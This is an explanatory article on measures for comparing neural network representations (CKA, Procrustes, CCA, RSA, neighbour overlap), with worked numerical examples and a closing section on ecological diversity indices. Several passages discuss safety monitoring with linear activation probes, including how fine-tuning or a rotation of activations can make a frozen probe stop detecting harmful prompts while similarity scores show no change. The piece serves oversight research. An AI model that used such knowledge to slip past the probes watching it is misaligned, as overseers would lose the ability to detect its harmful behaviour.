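# Axiomatic requirements for comparing representations across AI models

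## What is compared when two models' representations are compared?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units, or neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, for each input. When a language model receives a prompt, the activations of one layer form a long list of numbers from which the later layers compute the answer. Researchers who study representational similarity measure how alike such activations are in two networks, in two layers of one network, or in one network at two moments of its training. They have proposed dozens of measures, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same question, so researchers need to settle what a measure must satisfy before anyone relies on its score.

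Outputs are simpler to compare than representations because, when two classifiers sort images into the same classes, their third output stands for the same class in both. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), calls similarity between outputs functional similarity and sets out how it relates to representational similarity. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can also produce similar outputs from dissimilar activations, so comparing activations may reveal a difference that the answers to a given set of prompts do not show.

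### From prompts to a matrix

An analyst runs n prompts through a model and records the activations of one layer with p neurons. The result is a matrix X with n rows and p columns, where row i holds the whole layer's response to prompt i and column j holds the activations of neuron j across all the prompts. This matrix is the model's representation of those prompts at that layer. Running the same prompts through a second model gives a matrix Y, also with n rows but possibly with a different number of columns. For two of its tasks, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses a set of language models whose layer widths range from 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model produces separate activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst also has to pick a position, commonly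 the last token of the prompt, or average over several.

Both models must receive the same prompts because the two matrices initially correspond only by row. Row 12 of X and row 12 of Y represent the same prompt. If the prompts differed, a difference between the matrices could come from the inputs or the models. The analyst must also choose which prompts to use. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that no property of a measure can correct for this choice, since the analyst makes it before the matrix exists.

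The columns have no such link. Training starts from random weights, and what neuron 5 comes to respond to depends partly on those weights. If neurons 5 and 9 are swapped, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. In many current language models, the sign of a coordinate can also be flipped, with matching changes to the weights, without changing what the model computes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, gives the example of two models that compute the same function although coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other.

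In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, each with a different seed. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into recurring features) fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation aligned the two copies' activation spaces, the fraction of variance it explained was within 0.025 of its result on the copy it was fitted to. Both copies arranged the prompts in much the same way, but along different axes.

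Sweeney found that models descended from one base model keep 96.2–100% of their coordinates in place, so neuron 5 before fine-tuning is usually still neuron 5 afterwards. Between separately pretrained models, only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates had a match that held up from one set of prompts to another. But a common origin doesn't guarantee that coordinates stay in place, since McCann reports rotations even between checkpoints (saved states) of a single training run.

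### Five transformations, drawn with two neurons

The possible changes are easy to picture in a layer of two neurons. Each prompt is a point in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate is neuron 1's activation and the vertical coordinate is neuron 2's. Three prompts at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) form a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5.

- A permutation reorders the neurons. Swapping the two moves the prompts to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), the mirror image of the triangle across the diagonal. In symbols, X becomes XP, where P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.
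- An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the plane: X becomes XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. After a turn of 45 degrees, the second prompt, which used to activate neuron 1 alone, activates both neurons equally. The sides are still 3, 4 and 5. Permutations are a special case.
- Uniform scaling, which the literature calls isotropic, multiplies all activations by one positive number: X becomes aX. Doubling gives sides of 6, 8 and 10, and the triangle keeps its shape.
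- An invertible linear transformation is any linear change that a second one can undo: X becomes XA, where A has an inverse. Doubling neuron 1 alone moves the second prompt to (6, 0), and the sides become 6, 4 and about 7.2. The first prompt's nearest neighbour was the second prompt; now it is the third.
- A translation adds the same shift to every prompt: X becomes X + 1bᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones and b lists the shift for each neuron. Adding 10 to both neurons leaves the sides alone. Seen from the origin, however, the second and third prompts, formerly at right angles, now lie about 17 degrees apart.

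Klabunde and colleagues add a sixth class, the affine transformations, which combine an invertible linear transformation with a translation. The classes are not independent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that rotations and separate rescalings of each neuron can be combined to produce any invertible linear transformation. A measure that ignores both therefore ignores every invertible linear transformation.

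Many measures first centre the matrix by subtracting from each column its mean over the n prompts, so that every neuron averages zero. In the plane, this moves the triangle so that its centroid is at the origin. Translating the points therefore does not change the centred matrix.

### Scores, invariance and distance

A measure takes X and Y and returns a number. A similarity measure rises as the representations become more alike, often up to a maximum of 1, while a dissimilarity measure falls towards 0. A measure m is invariant to a class of transformations if applying any of them to either representation leaves the score unchanged, so that m(X, Y) = m(T(X), T′(Y)) for all X and Y and any T and T′ in the class.

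A measure that is invariant to a transformation cannot distinguish representations that differ only by that transformation. For example, the activations of two neurons on three prompts give three points in a plane, which form a triangle unless they lie on a line. A translation and an invertible linear transformation can turn any such triangle into any other, so a measure invariant to both would treat them all as identical. Klabunde and colleagues therefore require a measure to be invariant to the transformations that make no difference for the purpose at hand, and to no others.

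Some dissimilarities also behave like distances on a map. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) states the three axioms for representations, following a 2021 paper by Alex Williams and colleagues:

1. Equivalence: d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
2. Symmetry: d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
3. Triangle inequality: d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

The first axiom is looser than in ordinary geometry, where only identical points are at distance zero, because a representation and its rotated copy may count as the same point. The third axiom prevents two models from both being close to another model but far from each other. Williams argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that distances satisfying these axioms are the most versatile measures because they place a whole collection of brains or networks in one space, where standard tools such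 as clustering apply.

### Thirty-six measures and no agreement

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers 36 representational measures in six families. It lists only seven as satisfying the distance axioms, and one of those does so only in some configurations. The choice of measure matters because the measures do not always agree.

Similarity measures can give conflicting results even when they compare two training runs of the same network. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starts, then checked whether each measure matched a layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer, succeeded 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the most strongly correlated combinations of neurons, succeeded 1.4%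 of the time when its correlations were averaged. But on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, all the measures matched layers reasonably well.

Similarity measures also disagree about transformers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Under a weighted variant of CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. A researcher using the CCA variant would conclude that the two models had learned different things, while one using CKA would conclude the opposite. The paper also found CKA slow to detect the deletion of information that a classifier needs,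 so CKA is not the better measure in general.

Kornblith and colleagues called the problem of comparing representations "ill-defined" because nobody had settled which aspects of a representation a score should reflect. Seven years later, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) still describes the choice of measure as unsettled.

### Requirements and benchmark scores

One way to choose a measure is to state in advance the requirements, or axioms, that it must meet to be admissible for a given use. For example, an axiom might require that the score not change when the neurons are reordered. A proof can establish that a measure meets an axiom for every possible pair of matrices, while one counterexample is enough to rule the measure out for that use, however well it performs elsewhere.

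A benchmark instead tests a measure on a particular collection of models. Ding and colleagues collect a set of representations, choose one as the reference (usually that of the most accurate model), and compute two numbers for each of the others: its dissimilarity to the reference, and how much the two differ in some observable behaviour, such as accuracy on a test. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the two lists. ReSi, a larger benchmark, covers 14 architectures with ten seeds each, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which compared a new method with 24 existing measures on ReSi, notes that performance depends heavily on the task. A benchmark score is thus a matter of degree, and it holds for the models and behaviours in the collection, so it may not apply to a new model.

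Both approaches require judgement, because someone has to decide which transformations are unimportant or which behaviour the benchmark will track. Khaous and Wisniewski make a similar complaint about both. With no outside standard for a good score, they argue, researchers have tested measures against each other or against changes whose importance they can only argue for. Requirements have the advantage of making the judgement explicit, so others can dispute it. A reader who thinks that uneven stretching matters can reject that one requirement and see at once which measures become admissible.

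Ecologists also accumulated more indices of diversity and difference than anyone could use, then sorted them by stated properties. They describe a community by the abundance of each species at a site, so their data form a matrix like X, with sites as rows and species as columns. But an oak can be identified as the same species at two sites, whereas neuron 5 in one model need not correspond to neuron 5 in another. Any requirement that relies on matching species by name therefore needs rethinking before it applies to neurons.

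### What the comparisons are for

The requirements for a comparison depend on its use, and the uses considered here involve models that change. The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) explains that it means a gradual, cumulative change in how neurons respond to the same inputs while performance stays stable. Researchers who study language models use the term more loosely, for any change over time in how one system represents the same inputs, whether or not its behaviour also changes. The looser sense is the useful one for safety, because observers often don't yet know whether behaviour has changed and are trying to find out.

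The most direct use is to compare checkpoints of a model during further training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that when training on a new task eroded a model's alignment, there was a corresponding change in activation directions associated with alignment. But drift alone is weak evidence of harm, because *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found substantial drift under benign fine-tuning too.

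A second use is to check whether a monitor still works. Many monitors are linear probes, which are classifiers that flag a prompt as harmful, for example, when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. Google has put probes into production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe is frozen if its operators keep its old weights when the model changes. Suppose a frozen probe in the two-neuron layer depends only on neuron 1. A rotation of 90 degrees moves the information the probe used into neuron 2, so the probe fails, but a measure invariant to rotation shows no change.

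In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-related properties on two language models, updated the models, and counted how often a probe's AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by at least 0.05. This happened in 1–3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived, but in a direction that the old probes no longer detected.

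The third use is to apply a probe trained on one model to another, whose activations may have a different number of columns. Bakker and Louizos replace each prompt's activations with its angles to a shared set of reference prompts, which puts every model in the same coordinate system. Probes trained on one model and applied unchanged to another kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over chance, although some transfers failed even where the new model still encoded the property. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve the angles, but translation and uneven stretching change them, so the method works only to the extent that the two models differ by rotation and uniform scaling, with little translation or uneven stretching.

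## How do CKA, Procrustes and related measures turn activations into a score?

There are two common ways to reduce two matrices of activations to one number. Some measures find a transformation that aligns one representation with the other, then score the remaining mismatch. Others compute how similar every prompt is to every other prompt within each model, then compare the two resulting tables. In *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort existing measures into these two groups, but also prove that one measure belongs to both.

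### Four prompts and two models

Suppose the first two of four prompts concern chemistry and the last two concern computing. The first and third are harmful requests, and the second and fourth are harmless. Three patterns of activation across the prompts will be useful:

- u1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 separates the two topics.
- u2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 separates harmful from harmless.
- u3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 follows something unrelated, such as whether the prompt is phrased as a question.

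Each pattern has an average of zero and a length of 1, and no two are correlated. Models A and B have two neurons each. Model A's activations are 3·u1 and u2, and Model B's are 3·u1 and u3.

| Prompt | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemistry, harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Chemistry, harmless | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3. Computing, harmful | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
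| 4. Computing, harmless | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The squared activations add up to 9 for the topic neuron and 1 for the other neuron, so topic accounts for 90% of the variance in both models. (Variance here means this sum of squares, and dividing it by the number of prompts would not change any of the scores below.) In model A, a linear probe that reads neuron 2 separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. No linear probe can do this in model B, because the harmful prompts are at opposite corners of a rectangle. If B were a later checkpoint of A, an overseer would want to know about this change.

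### Linear CKA

The analyst first centres both matrices, which changes nothing here because every column already averages zero. The analyst then computes a table of similarities within each model, K = XXᵀ for model A and L = YYᵀ for model B. Entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for prompts i and j. The first row of K is (2.5, 2, −2, −2.5), so apart from itself, prompt 1 is most similar to prompt 2, which shares its topic, and least similar to prompt 4, which shares neither topic nor harmfulness. The first row of L is (2.5, 2, −2.5, −2), the same values with the last two swapped.

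CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. In the example the products of matching entries add up to 81, and each table has a norm of √82. CKA is therefore 81/82, or 0.988, on a scale from 0 to 1.

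Kornblith and colleagues point out that the second form of the equation computes the same number from pairs of neurons, one from each model. It squares the dot product of each pair's activations and adds up the results. In the example, only the two topic neurons have a nonzero dot product, which is 9. The second form also takes less computation when there are more prompts than neurons, since XᵀY has one row per neuron in one model and one column per neuron in the other.

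Without the division, CKA would be just its numerator, which is (up to a constant) a statistic called HSIC that grows with the overall size of the activations. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, linear HSIC succeeded only 22.2% of the time, while linear CKA almost always succeeded.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, which decreases as the distance between two prompts grows. The analyst chooses how quickly it decreases. With this setting at 0.4 or 0.8 of the median distance, RBF CKA scored at least 99.1% on the matching test, but at 0.2 it scored 80.6%. Most researchers use the linear version. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing architectures and training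 settings.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes distance involves an explicit alignment. The analyst centres each matrix and usually divides it by its Frobenius norm, so that both have a norm of 1. The distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Nobody has to search through rotations, because the problem has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives

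‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on Q. The largest value the trace can reach is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. This sum is the nuclear norm, ‖XᵀY‖∗. For matrices with a norm of 1, then,

d² = 2 − 2s, where s = ‖XᵀY‖∗

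and s is a similarity between 0 and 1.

Both matrices in the example have a squared norm of 10, and XᵀY has a single non-zero entry, 9. After the division, s = 9/10 = 0.9 and d² = 0.2. No rotation of B improves the match, because the topic neurons already coincide. The remaining mismatch, between u2 and u3, has a squared length of 2, which gives the same 0.2 after dividing by 10.

Papers report this result in different forms, so the "Procrustes score" of the same two models can be 0.9, 0.2, 0.45 or 0.71. The first value is s itself. Ding and colleagues give the squared distance, here 0.2, which runs from 0 to 2 for normalised matrices. Others give d, here 0.45, or the angle whose cosine is s. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) rescales the angle to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical shapes, which would give 0.71.

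The definition with Q requires X and Y to have the same number of columns, but the nuclear norm formula for d² also works for models of different widths. It gives the same answer as padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros and then rotating.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA allows much more freedom than a rotation. It looks for a weighted sum of model A's neurons and a weighted sum of model B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model, and continues until the narrower representation, with p neurons, has no directions left. Researchers usually summarise the list by its mean or by the mean of the squares:

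mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

A shortcut gives the same score and makes the mechanism clearer. It whitens each matrix, rescaling its directions so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then sums the squared dot products between the columns of the two whitened matrices and divides by p. Whitening model A turns 3·u1 into u1 and leaves u2 unchanged. The two topic patterns correlate perfectly, and the best remaining pair, u2 and u3, has a correlation of zero, so the score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

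Whitening amplifies every direction to the same level, including those that are mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA becomes sensitive to small perturbations when some directions in a matrix are far weaker than others. There are two common remedies. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the weakest principal components (the uncorrelated directions into which the variance can be divided) before running CCA, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, that threshold keeps both directions and the score stays at 0.5, but a threshold of 85% would keep only the topic and give a score of 1. Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction and weights each correlation by how strongly the corresponding sum overlaps with the original neurons. In the example, the weights are 3 and 1, so the score is 0.75.

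### Why the scores differ

The measures compare the same two matrices and agree on what the matrices share. They differ in how much a shared pattern counts. Kornblith and colleagues show this by writing CKA and CCA in terms of principal components. Let aᵢ be the patterns across prompts along model A's principal components, with variances λᵢ, and let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same for model B. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ·bⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

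mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)² / p

CCA and CKA both use the overlap (aᵢ·bⱼ)², but CKA multiplies it by the two variances. When both models contain the same pattern with the same variance, CKA weights the pattern in proportion to its squared variance. Procrustes similarity weights it in proportion to its variance, and CCA gives it a weight of 1 whatever its variance.

A third model makes the consequence plainer. Model C, with neurons 3·u3 and u2, keeps the harm pattern and loses the topic.

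| Measure | Weight of topic | Weight of harm | A and B (harm lost) | A and C (topic lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 81 | 1 | 81/82 = 0.988 | 1/82 = 0.012 |
| Procrustes similarity | 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

Losing the harm pattern barely lowers CKA, while losing the topic lowers it almost to zero. CCA gives both losses the same score, so the score doesn't show which one happened. The measures disagree only because topic and harm have unequal variance. If the variances were equal, every score in the table would be 0.5. The disagreement grows quickly as the variances move apart. With a topic variance of 100 instead of 9, CKA between A and B would be 0.9999 and Procrustes similarity would be 0.99.

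Cloos and colleagues derive the same pattern for data of any size. They replace the k-th principal component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance and compare the result with the original. CKA is then approximately the sum of the squared variances of the unchanged components, divided by the same sum over all components. The formula for Procrustes similarity is the same, but without the squares. Models A and B fit the formulas exactly, with u3 serving as the noise. The predictions also matched the scores they computed on five sets of monkey brain recordings.

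In the same paper, Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a recording. When they maximised a Procrustes score, the weaker components of the recording appeared fairly early. When they maximised CKA, those components appeared only once the score was high. They also adjusted the numbers to bring both scores to chosen targets at once, to find which combinations are possible. For the recording they used, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could vary widely when CKA was high.

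Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the weights in terms of probes. They assign each prompt a random target value, fit the best linear readout of these targets from each model, and take the dot product of the two readouts' outputs. Averaging this over many random targets and normalising gives CKA or mean squared CCA, depending on what the fitting procedure penalises.

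For CKA, the penalty is on large weights, which makes weak patterns hard to amplify. Both models return the topic pattern u1 at a strength of 9 when it is the target. When the target is the harm pattern u2, model A returns it at a strength of only 1, and model B returns nothing. For CCA, the penalty is on large outputs, so model A returns u1 and u2 equally strongly. On this account, a CKA of 0.988 describes average agreement over all possible targets, dominated by the ones that are easy to read, so it doesn't estimate how well one particular probe, such as a harm probe, would transfer between the models. Procrustes distance is less closely related to readouts. A small distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average, but they can also agree on average when the distance is larger.

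### Comparing distances, predictions, neurons and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists have used since 2008, resembles CKA. The analyst computes the dissimilarity of every pair of prompts within each model, then correlates the two lists. In the example, the squared Euclidean distances for the six pairs of prompts are 1, 9, 10, 10, 9, 1 in model A and 1, 10, 9, 9, 10, 1 in model B.

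RSA is a family of measures, and its members can differ as much as CKA and CCA do. The cosine between the two lists is 0.995, but Spearman's rank correlation, a traditional choice, is 0.5. Ranking discards the large gap between 1 and 9, which reflects the topic, and gives the swap of 9 and 10 as much weight as anything else in the list.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that one version of RSA is the same measure as linear CKA. The analyst arranges each model's squared distances in a table, centres the table so that every row and column sums to zero, and takes the cosine between the two models' tables. In the example, centring lowers the score from 0.995 to exactly 81/82. Without centring, the cosine can't reach zero. For three prompts in a plane, it never falls below 1/3, even when CKA is zero. The proof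 does not extend to rank correlations, so a published RSA score is equivalent to linear CKA only if it is the cosine between centred tables of squared distances.

Linear regression measures how much of one representation is predictable from the other. The analyst fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of the neurons of Y and reports R², the share of X's total variance that the fit explains. Model B predicts model A's topic neuron perfectly and its harm neuron not at all, so R² is 0.9. The result can depend on the direction of prediction. Predicting a model with the single neuron 3·u1 from A gives an R² of 1, but predicting A from that model gives only 0.9. An unrestricted regression with many neurons and few prompts can fit almost anything, so researchers who compare networks with brains often add a penalty on large weights and test the fit on held-out conditions, as Cloos and colleagues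 do.

Soft matching pairs individual neurons instead of mixing them. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes this as a transport problem. Each model has a total weight of one, divided equally among its neurons. A transport plan moves the first model's weight onto the second model's neurons, and each move carries a penalty equal to the amount moved times the squared distance between the two neurons' activations across the prompts. The plan with the smallest total penalty defines the distance. If the models have the same number of neurons, the plan matches them one to one. Otherwise, neurons split their weight.

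A simpler rule would match each neuron to the most similar neuron in the other model. Khosla and Williams show that this fails for wide networks, which contain a close match for almost any neuron. They construct two networks that have zero similarity to each other but both match a third, wider network perfectly.

A related score averages the correlations between matched neurons. For models A and B it is 0.5, because one pair correlates perfectly and the other not at all. Soft matching is sensitive to rotation, unlike CKA, Procrustes similarity and CCA. When model A is compared with a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees, those three measures all return 1, while the average correlation between matched neurons drops to 0.63.

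Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only local information. For each prompt, the analyst finds the k most similar prompts in each model, usually by cosine similarity, then divides the number of prompts in both sets by the number in either. The score is the average over prompts. *ReSi* (2024) also includes rank similarity, a variant that accounts for the order of the shared neighbours.

In the example, the score depends on k. Each prompt's nearest neighbour in both models is the other prompt on the same topic, so k = 1 gives a perfect score of 1. The second-nearest neighbour is on the other topic, but in model A it has the same harmfulness as the original prompt and in model B it has the opposite harmfulness, so the overlap at k = 2 is 1/3. At k = 3 every prompt is a neighbour of every other, and the score is 1 again.

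### How the main measures are connected

Procrustes distance is the measure that belongs on both sides of the division by Harvey, Larsen and Williams. Physicists use a quantity called the Bures distance to tell quantum states apart, and it applies to any two matrices of the same kind as K and L, the tables of similarities between prompts. Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance between K and L. The normalised Bures similarity,

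tr((K^½ L K^½)^½) / √(tr K · tr L)

likewise equals the Procrustes similarity s. An analyst can therefore obtain the 0.9 for models A and B from the two tables alone, without rotating anything.

Procrustes and CKA compare the same two tables but use different norms. Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares. In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three. Each score also places only wide limits on the other.

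Procrustes and CCA are the two ends of a continuous range. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) whiten the matrices by an adjustable amount before rotating them. The setting α runs from 1 (centring only), which gives Procrustes similarity, to 0 (full whitening), which gives the mean canonical correlation. Models A and B score 0.9 at α = 1, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 0. Whitening also turns CKA into a CCA measure, because linear CKA on fully whitened matrices equals the mean squared canonical correlation when the models have equal width. Much of the disagreement between measures therefore comes from how the analyst prepares the matrices.

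### What each measure is invariant to

Klabunde and colleagues list the invariances of every measure in their survey, assuming activations are prepared as originally proposed for that measure. The table below follows their list for the measures described here and adds a few entries where other preparations or distances are common.

| Measure | Preparation | Permutation | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Translation | Invertible linear transformation |
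|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean or mean squared) | centred | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | centred, weak components removed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | centred | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes | none | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procrustes | centred, norm of 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distances compared by correlation | none | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
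| Linear regression | centred | yes | yes | yes | yes | predictor only |
| Soft matching distance | centred, norm of 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap, cosine similarity | none | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | none | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The original form of RSA compares prompts by correlating their activations across neurons instead of measuring Euclidean distances, so it is not invariant to rotation. For regression, Kornblith and colleagues note that the fitted weights absorb any stretching of the predicting representation, but stretching the predicted one changes how much each direction contributes to R². SVCCA loses the broad invariance of CCA at the truncation step because, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) explains, an uneven stretch can change which components are strong enough to be kept.

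The two Procrustes rows show how much the distance depends on preprocessing. Adding 10 to every activation of model B, or doubling them all, changes the distance between the raw matrices but not between the centred and normalised ones.

Linear CKA is also sensitive to redundancy, which matters when comparing models of different widths. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling features changes the score, even between networks with the same essential features. If model A gained eight more copies of its harm neuron, it would carry no new information, but its CKA with the original model would be 0.78. CCA would still be 1 because the copies add no new direction.

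Analysts sometimes standardise each neuron, dividing its activations by their standard deviation so that no neuron dominates. In the example, this gives topic and harm equal weight and lowers the CKA between models A and B from 0.988 to 0.5, which makes the loss of the harm pattern visible. But the effect of standardising depends on which directions the neurons represent. In the copy of model A rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons already have the same variance, so standardising leaves topic dominant there but not in the original. The CKA between model A and its rotated copy then falls from 1 to 0.78. Two papers can therefore both report "linear CKA" but use measures with different invariances, because one standardised the neurons and the other did not.

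## How did ecologists decide what a diversity index must satisfy?

Ecologists, too, have used one name for several measures. The "Simpson index" of a community can be the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species, the probability that they belong to different species, or the reciprocal of the first probability. For 20 equally common species, these are 0.05, 0.95 and 20. Daly, Baetens and De Baets (2018), in *Ecological Diversity*, warn researchers to check which version an author means.

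A diversity index takes the relative abundances of the species at a site, which add up to 1, and returns a single number. The surplus of such indices led Stuart Hurlbert to write in 1971 that "species diversity has become a nonconcept", because the term no longer meant anything more definite than "something to do with community structure". Daly and colleagues think each index suits some purpose, so none is wrong in itself. On their reading, Hurlbert's point was that the indices behave too differently to be interchangeable in general statements about diversity.

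### One family of indices

Suppose community A has four species with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and community B has three equally common species. An ecologist who counts species will call A more diverse, but one who cares about how equal the shares are will choose B.

In 1973 Mark Hill showed that several popular indices, once rescaled, belong to a single family. If pᵢ is the share of species i, the Hill number of order q is

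D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum covers only the species that are present. The formula breaks down at q = 1 and q = ∞, but it approaches a limit at each, and those limits complete the family.

| Order q | Hill number | Usual name | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of species present | species richness | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.56 | 3 |
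| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | inverse Simpson concentration | 1.92 | 3 |
| ∞ | 1 / (largest pᵢ) | Berger–Parker index | 1.43 | 3 |

*Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) explains a Hill number as the average rarity of the individuals in a community, where q determines the kind of average. The rarity of a species is 1/pᵢ, so the dominant species in A has a rarity of 1.43 and the others each have a rarity of 10. At q = 0 the Hill number is the arithmetic mean, 0.7 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. At q = 1 it is the geometric mean and at q = 2 the harmonic mean, which give progressively less weight to rare species.

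If a community has n equally common species, every species has a rarity of n, so every kind of average of their rarities is n. Ecologists call an index with this property an effective number. The value of 2.56 for community A means that, at order 1, community A is as diverse as a community of 2.56 equally common species.

The order matters in practice. Leinster describes data by the ecologist Kari Ellingsen on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order. Leinster recommends plotting D_q against q, a curve called a diversity profile. The profile of B is flat at 3, while that of A falls from 4 and crosses it near q = 0.63. Publishing the whole curve prevents researchers from choosing whichever order supports their conclusion.

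Hurlbert's preferred index, the expected number of species in a random sample of m individuals, is also a combination of Hill numbers. For two individuals it is 2 − 1/D₂, because the sample contains two species unless both individuals belong to the same species, which happens with probability 1/D₂.

### Why halving the species should halve the diversity

Hill's formula shows how the indices are related but gives no reason to prefer a Hill number to the Shannon entropy from which it can be calculated. Lou Jost gave a reason in two papers, *Entropy and Diversity* (2006) and *Partitioning Diversity into Independent Alpha and Beta Components* (2007). He compared an entropy to the radius of a sphere. The radius can serve as an index of volume because a larger radius always means a larger volume, but halving the radius does not halve the volume.

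Suppose a community of 20 equally common species loses 10 of them, and the other 10 stay equally common. Its Hill number falls from 20 to 10 at every order. Shannon entropy falls from ln 20 to ln 10 (3.00 to 2.30), a loss of 23%. The Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two random individuals belong to different species, falls from 0.95 to 0.90, a loss of about 5%. The discrepancy grows with the number of species. In Jost's example, a continent loses half of its 30 million equally common species. Shannon entropy drops from 17.2 to 16.5, and the Gini–Simpson index changes only in the eighth decimal place.

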